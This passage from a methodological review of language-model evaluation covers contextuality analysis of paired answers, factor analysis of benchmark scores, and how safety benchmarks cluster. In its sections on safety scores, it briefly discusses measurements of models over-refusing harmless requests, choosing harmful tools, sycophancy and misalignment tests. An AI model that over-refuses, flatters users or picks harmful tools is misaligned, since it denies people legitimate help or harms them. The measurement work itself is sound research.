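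The corrected degree of contextuality was zero in all 16 groups tested. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, each answered four cases in two prompt styles at a temperature of 0.2, which makes eight groups per model. With 12 draws in each context, each group has 48 rows and each model has 384.

The correction was decisive in an insurance case where the prompt told the models to treat the paired questions as unordered.

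| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| s_odd | 8/3 | 23/6 |
| Δ | 2/3 | 11/6 |
| s_odd − 2 − Δ | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier result, with only half of Δ subtracted | 1/3 | 11/12 |

For Gemma, the correct calculation is

23/6 − 2 − 11/6 = 0

An earlier version of the analysis had measured the shifts as changes in the probability of a yes, which add up to 11/12. But s_odd uses answers coded as +1 and −1, and on that scale an average moves twice as far as the probability. Subtracting 11/12 instead of 11/6 left

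23/6 − 2 − 11/12 = 11/12

which looked like strong contextuality. The whole excess was direct influence that the analysis had counted at half its size. Under the other style of prompt, which gave the model a neutral reviewer's role, the same case had no shift at all (s_odd was 2 and Δ was 0).

The zeros do not show that these models are free of contextuality, because a positive score was impossible with these data. In 56 of the 64 tables of paired answers, neither answer varied across the 12 draws, and in the other eight, only one did. Tuan proves that a single constant answer anywhere in the loop forces the degree to zero. The analyst can cut the loop at that answer and join the tables in a chain, and the two ends must match because the answer never varies. Twelve draws are also too few to show that an answer is truly constant, since a different answer with a 10% probability would fail to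 appear in 12 draws 28% of the time.

Tuan chose the cases after looking at earlier results, and the logs do not record random seeds or the order of the calls. Tuan also co-founded the company whose platform the wider project serves, and so has a commercial interest in the product. This interest is a reason to be cautious about the project's claims for its own model, which this audit did not test. It matters less for the correction, because the correction removed a striking result and anyone can check it by hand.

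The most useful finding may be about the wording of the questions. In a healthcare case, Qwen's answer about permission changed between contexts half the time. After Tuan separated "is this permitted?" from "is the evidence ready?", the answer stopped changing. The problem was visible in the shift in the marginal but not in the degree of contextuality, which was zero both before and after the rewording.

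### Does the correction isolate anything of interest?

Tezzin, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality analysis of disturbing data cannot preserve core Kochen–Specker principles*, doubt that any correction of this kind can be consistent. They start from four principles that contextuality satisfies when direct influence is absent:

- Results without randomness are noncontextual.
- Discarding information cannot make noncontextual results contextual.
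- Calculating new answers from the recorded ones cannot do so either.
- Two independent sets of noncontextual results remain noncontextual when an analyst combines them.

They prove that no definition of contextuality can satisfy all four principles if it also covers data with direct influence. A simplified version of the proof uses a coin that is tossed in each of four contexts and a card that reads "yes" in the first three contexts and "no" in the fourth. The card has no randomness and the coin is the same in every context, so the combination is noncontextual by the first and fourth principles.

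We now record whether the coin and the card match, counting heads as yes, and throw the card away. The new answer is yes half the time in every context, so the direct influence is no longer visible. The coin and the new answer agree in the first three contexts and disagree in the fourth. Finally, we call the coin K in contexts 1 and 2 and L in contexts 3 and 4, and we call the new answer M in contexts 1 and 3 and N in contexts 2 and 4. This is the four-question CHSH arrangement, with a sum of 4 and no shift in any marginal. It is contextual under the original definition, even though none of the steps should create contextuality. The published proof uses a biased coin so that its final table is also possible in quantum theory.

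Evaluators often recode answers in this way. For example, a sycophancy test may record whether the model agreed with the user rather than which view it expressed. The choice of coding can determine whether an influence appears as a shift in the marginals or as contextuality.

Tezzin and colleagues also object to the size of the correction. Contextuality-by-Default assumes the least direct influence consistent with the marginals. They argue that once an analyst knows some influence is present, it is hard to defend the assumption that it is no stronger than this minimum. Assuming the minimum also makes it as easy as possible to declare results contextual.

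The correction is still useful for checking exaggerated claims, as Tuan's audit shows. A positive result would mean that the observed shifts alone cannot reconcile the tables. But an evaluator rarely needs that result to make a practical decision. Kumar and colleagues argue that contextuality means each context needs its own evaluation, but a large direct influence already means that each context needs one.

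Tezzin and colleagues suggest replacing the minimum with a causal model that states which questions can affect which answers. The results would be contextual if no causal model with those links could produce them. They leave open whether such a theory can be built to tolerate sampling error. Language models are a favourable case because evaluators know much of the causal structure. If a language model answers the first question before it receives the second, the second question cannot affect the first answer. Evaluators can also measure the first answer's influence on the second by inserting different first answers, as Armstrong did, instead of assuming that the influence is as small as possible.

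### Do a model's probabilities count as repeated answers?

Lo et al. and Kang read probabilities from their models, while Kumar et al. and Tuan sampled answers. For a model that replies with a single word, the two methods agree given enough samples, if the evaluator samples at temperature 1 with no other restrictions. Reading the probability is then better because it removes sampling error.

At other temperatures, the two methods can give different verdicts. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a probability of 55% becomes a sampling rate of 59.9%. In the BERT test, 55% is within the sheaf-theoretic limits but 59.9% is not. As the temperature approaches zero, the answers become fixed and Contextuality-by-Default can never find contextuality. The temperature is therefore part of the protocol, and a verdict applies only to the temperature used.

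BERT's probabilities are further from real answers because the rescaling ignores every word except the two nouns. If BERT gives "apple" a probability of 0.002 and "strawberry" 0.001, the analysis records a two-thirds chance of "apple", although BERT would almost always have chosen some other word. In current models that reason before answering, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning, so an evaluator has to average over many samples of reasoning and loses most of the advantage of reading probabilities.

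### What a decisive test would need

For a decisive test on a current model, experimenters would have to ask both questions of a pair in the same session and record both answers. Sienicki recommends isolated instances, random choice of questions, controlled repeated sampling and estimates of uncertainty. The last three would improve any of these experiments, but isolation settles the result in advance, because separate calls that share nothing always have a joint distribution.

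The wording of the questions must not determine how the answers relate, as it did for BERT, and the answers have to vary. An evaluator could use a pilot to discard questions that always get the same answer, then run the main test on fresh data. Each ordering of the questions and of the answer options needs its own analysis, because pooling orderings can create contextuality that none of them has separately.

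A longer loop would make a positive result more informative. For random loops in which every answer is yes half the time, *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* puts the contextual share at 2ⁿ⁻¹/n!, where n is the number of questions. This is 67% for three questions, 33% for four and 4% for six.

The sample must also be far larger than 12 draws per context. Chance differences between contexts inflate Δ because the criterion ignores their sign. With four questions, true rates of 50% and 12 draws per context, chance alone adds about 1.3 to Δ on average, enough to hide a large effect. In simulations with 8,192 draws per context, Tuan used a cautious interval of ±0.23 around the degree of contextuality, which was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With this interval, Tuan confirmed contextuality in every selected system with a true degree of 0.80 and in none with a degree of 0.25. Narrowing the interval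 to ±0.05 would take about 178,000 draws per context, though less cautious methods would need fewer.

The evaluator should run the same analysis on two simple programs, one that is contextual by design and one that is not. This check would have exposed the faulty CHSH formula. If the model's results are contextual, the evaluator should then repeat the sessions, deleting the first question and answer before asking the second question. Any contextuality that disappears depended on the text of the conversation, and an ordinary causal model can describe that dependence.

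## Does a combined score predict results on other tests?

Even when analysts can combine results, the profile may only summarize the tests that went into it. Adding latent traits to a profile improves its fit to those results, whether or not the traits are real, because each trait gives the analyst more values to adjust. Results left out of the fit are harder to predict, and a trait that only captures noise makes those predictions worse.

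How hard it is to predict scores depends on which ones the analyst hides. Hiding scattered scores shows whether the profile can fill gaps for models and tests it already covers. Hiding most of a new model's scores shows whether the profile also works for later models. Nobody can predict scores on a new test from ability alone, because the prediction also depends on the test's difficulty.

### Principal components and factors

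Suppose an analyst gives many models two mathematics tests and two coding tests and finds these correlations.

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The analyst first rescales each test to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of this total as possible. It weights all four tests equally and has a variance of 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0, or 75% of the total. The next component gives mathematics and coding weights of opposite sign. Its variance is 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, or 15% of the total.

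Factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one. With a single factor f, a model's score on test j is

zⱼ = λⱼ f + εⱼ

where λⱼ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and εⱼ is the part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Multiplying the correlation between the two maths tests by the correlation between the two coding tests should therefore give the same result as multiplying two maths–coding correlations that cover all four tests, since both products contain the same four loadings. In the table, the first product is 0.64 and the other is 0.36. One factor can't reproduce these correlations, even though one component captures 75% of the variance.

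Analysts often use parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. They generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep a component only if its variance is larger than random scores usually produce. With many models, random components have variances near 1, so analysts would drop the component that contrasts maths with coding.

### The evidence for one dimension

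Scores on real benchmarks tend to rise together. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some pairs may have as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough. Epoch's index correlates more strongly with the same benchmarks, at a median of 0.90, but this doesn't show that it can predict results on other tests, because the index already includes these benchmarks' scores.

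*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

They also gave ten models three tests adapted from human psychology. The average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, so a general score predicted performance on unfamiliar tasks quite well. But scores on one part of the new set, visual puzzles where the model has to complete a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard average. With so few models, the true correlation could be moderate, but a score that predicts overall performance well can still predict performance on one kind of task poorly.

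### "Claudiness" and other dimensions

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures about half the variance and has a positive weight for every benchmark listed. The second component is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Its weights are positive for tests of agents that do office work or operate a computer, and negative for vision tests and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

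Epoch describes two possible reasons for the large general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds produce similar correlations, but on tests that no developer has prepared for, a general score should predict results well in the deep world and poorly in the contingent one. Such tests are hard to find because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world.

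A single ability scale fails more obviously when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, and one scale cannot produce both rankings. An extended version of Epoch's index therefore uses four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the score table was filled, and repeated fits produced different axes until the analysts assumed that human experts do at least as well as average people on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve.

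The number of large factors can also depend on the curve that links ability to scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 sets of reasoning tasks. With straight lines, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. With S-shaped curves, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding model size to the analysis barely changed these shares, so the difference came from the change of curve.

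Kearns also tested predictions by leaving out one set of tasks at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156 for Kearns's model, which combines latent factors with model size, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. Kearns's model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

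### Models from different years

Pooling old and new models can create a correlation that exists in neither group. Suppose four old models score 20% or 30% on each of two tests, in every combination, and four new models score 70% or 80%, also in every combination. Within each group, a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other. Across all eight models, the correlation is 0.96, because the new models are better at both.

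The same thing happens on real benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. If a benchmark covers only recent models, its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares four periods using the same four benchmarks to see how the general component has changed over time.

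| Release period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general component weakened as models that reason at length began to specialize. Four models are far too few to show this, because even random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer also calls the results provisional because of the small samples.

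A larger comparison in the same paper covers 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component captured 90% of the variance before Krakauer removed each benchmark's upward trend over time, and 77% afterward. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Kearns similarly found that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters. Pooling models of different ages and sizes therefore makes the general factor look stronger than it is among similar models, but doesn't account for all of it.

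These adjustments remove real progress along with the inflation. Someone tracking AI progress over several years needs the part of the score that rises with time, while a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month needs what is left after the adjustments.

### Do tests of paid work measure something different?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful of these studies. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis, then tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks with several steps and tools, measure anything that a general score misses. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which tests every model with the same software, so differences between testers could not affect the results.

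The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a base model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept 421 of them and 12 benchmarks. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and the main results come from these.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks had a factor of their own. Parallel analysis found only one factor across all the benchmarks, both before and after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, so by the rule set in advance there was no separate economic factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one. A set of hard command-line coding tasks that Zhu had not classed as economic also loaded highest on that factor, so it may have more to do with agent work than with paid work.

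For the predictive test, Zhu used the following procedure:

1. Choose one economic benchmark as the target and remove it from the table.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
3. Use the other four groups to estimate factors from the remaining 11 benchmarks and to learn how the target score depends on them.
4. Predict the target score for the group set aside.
5. Repeat this for every group and every economic benchmark.

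The table shows how much of the variation in the hidden scores each method predicted, averaged over the four economic benchmarks.

| Information used | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

Using three factors gave a gain of 3.7 percentage points, with an interval from 1.9 to 5.5, and removed about a sixth of the error left by the simple average. The gain was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, so near-duplicates do not explain it. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. They therefore captured information that the average misses, but that information was not specific to paid work.

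The advantage of several factors over a simple average is small enough that the choice of prediction method can reverse it. Zhu's main comparison used a linear method. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the simple average on all four economic benchmarks. The tree methods made larger errors overall, which is a reason to trust the linear result more.

Each time one of the four economic benchmarks was hidden, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu notes that hiding all four together would be a stricter test, but did not run it. The procedure also needs some models with known scores on the target benchmark, so it cannot predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has run.

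### Why the structural and predictive tests disagree

Zhu's explanation is that the two tests use different thresholds. Each of the 12 benchmarks was rescaled to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12. The first component accounted for 9.53, leaving 2.47 for the other 11. To count as a second factor, a component needed a variance above 1.57, almost two-thirds of the remainder. The largest of the 11 had a variance of 0.91.

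A dimension can improve predictions even if it is too small for parallel analysis to count as a factor. In the example with two maths tests and two coding tests, parallel analysis would not count the difference between maths and coding as a factor. The average of the other three tests predicts 57% of the variation in Maths 2, but giving the other maths test more weight than the coding tests raises this to 67%.

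The number of factors therefore depends on the rule used to choose it as well as on the data. In Zhu's data, four factors scored best on one standard measure of fit. Adding a factor improves that score only if the fit improves enough to justify the extra values. Zhu also cites a study that used looser rules and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

The choice of models matters too. In the three-factor version, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, or 90.2% with only one configuration per base model. Adjusting for release date lowered the share by 14.9 points in the full set and 24.1 points in the reduced one. The interval for the full set ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so 96 configurations are too few to measure the effect of date precisely. Converting scores to log-odds raised the largest factor's share to 91.8%, whereas a similar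 change split the dominant factor in Kearns's data.

### Predicting scores from mixed protocols

Most published scores come from many testers with different set-ups. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 such scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of the scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the smallest errors. The first was general capability, and the second separated coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web-search agent tasks.

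With half of each model's known scores hidden, the final method had a median error of 4.6 percentage points. A more realistic test covered 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five scores from the new model. The median error was 4.83 points. A few results can therefore predict the rest fairly closely, though half of the errors in each test were larger than the median.

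Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method predicts roughly what score someone would publish for a model, given the usual mixture of prompts, scaffolds and reasoning settings, so it cannot replace a test under a particular protocol. They point out that different testing software can change a model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points, which is about the size of the method's typical error.

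### Is there comparable evidence for safety scores?

Safety scores fit a single scale much less well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and had complete results for 134. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors, which the team named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

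Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with those of the other two. A model that refused everything would score 100%, 100% and 0% on these three tests, for an average "safety score" of 67%. Adding another benchmark like HarmBench would raise the average to 75%, even though the model hadn't changed.

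The factors may also partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored. General or specially trained language models judged the answers for all four benchmarks in the refusal group. Both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group used simple text matching, and both in the truthfulness group used smaller scoring models. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, fell outside the refusal group, and each was grouped with the benchmark whose scoring method was most similar to its own. Rescoring all the saved answers with one judge would show how much of this grouping remains.

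The team did successfully predict results for models left out of the fit. Three sets of 25 questions reproduced the models' order on the three groups of benchmarks, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. But the questions came from those same benchmarks, so this shows that a short test can replace a long one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether the benchmarks predict safety in real use. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise estimates a separate "latent safety ability" for each benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the benchmarks have anything in common.

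*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that models near the top and bottom of the rankings mostly kept their places when the benchmark or scoring method changed, but one model in the middle had ranks that spanned nine positions. This is consistent with the low reliability of the composite safety score in Gringras's study.

A general capability score does not reliably predict safety results either. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how often models chose harmful tools and found a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety, so capability accounted for about 1% of the variation. The relationship also changes with the sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and results on misalignment tests was −0.45 for 21 models. It weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40 models, and was +0.07 among the 19 added models.

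### What a single number is good for

A single capability score is good evidence of progress over several years, because the differences between generations are large and appear on most benchmarks. It also gives a reasonable rough ranking of models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their completed table preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings on each benchmark, with a five-point margin on the true scores. For models released at about the same time, a buyer should also look at the individual benchmarks closest to the intended use.

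Evaluators can also use the score to decide which results to check. If a model does far better or worse on one benchmark than its other results predict, the evaluator has a reason to look for leaked questions, a scoring fault or an unusual strength.

A claim about one behaviour under one protocol needs its own test. Even in Zhu's data, where every model was tested under the same conditions, predictions from the simple average had a typical error of about half a standard deviation. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 7 points, which is too large an error to show that a model stays below a safety limit or matches a reference model. Predictions are even less reliable for a propensity that depends on the set-up. For example, a single score for Claude Opus 4.6 cannot predict its sycophancy results both with and without map-reduce in Gringras's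 study.
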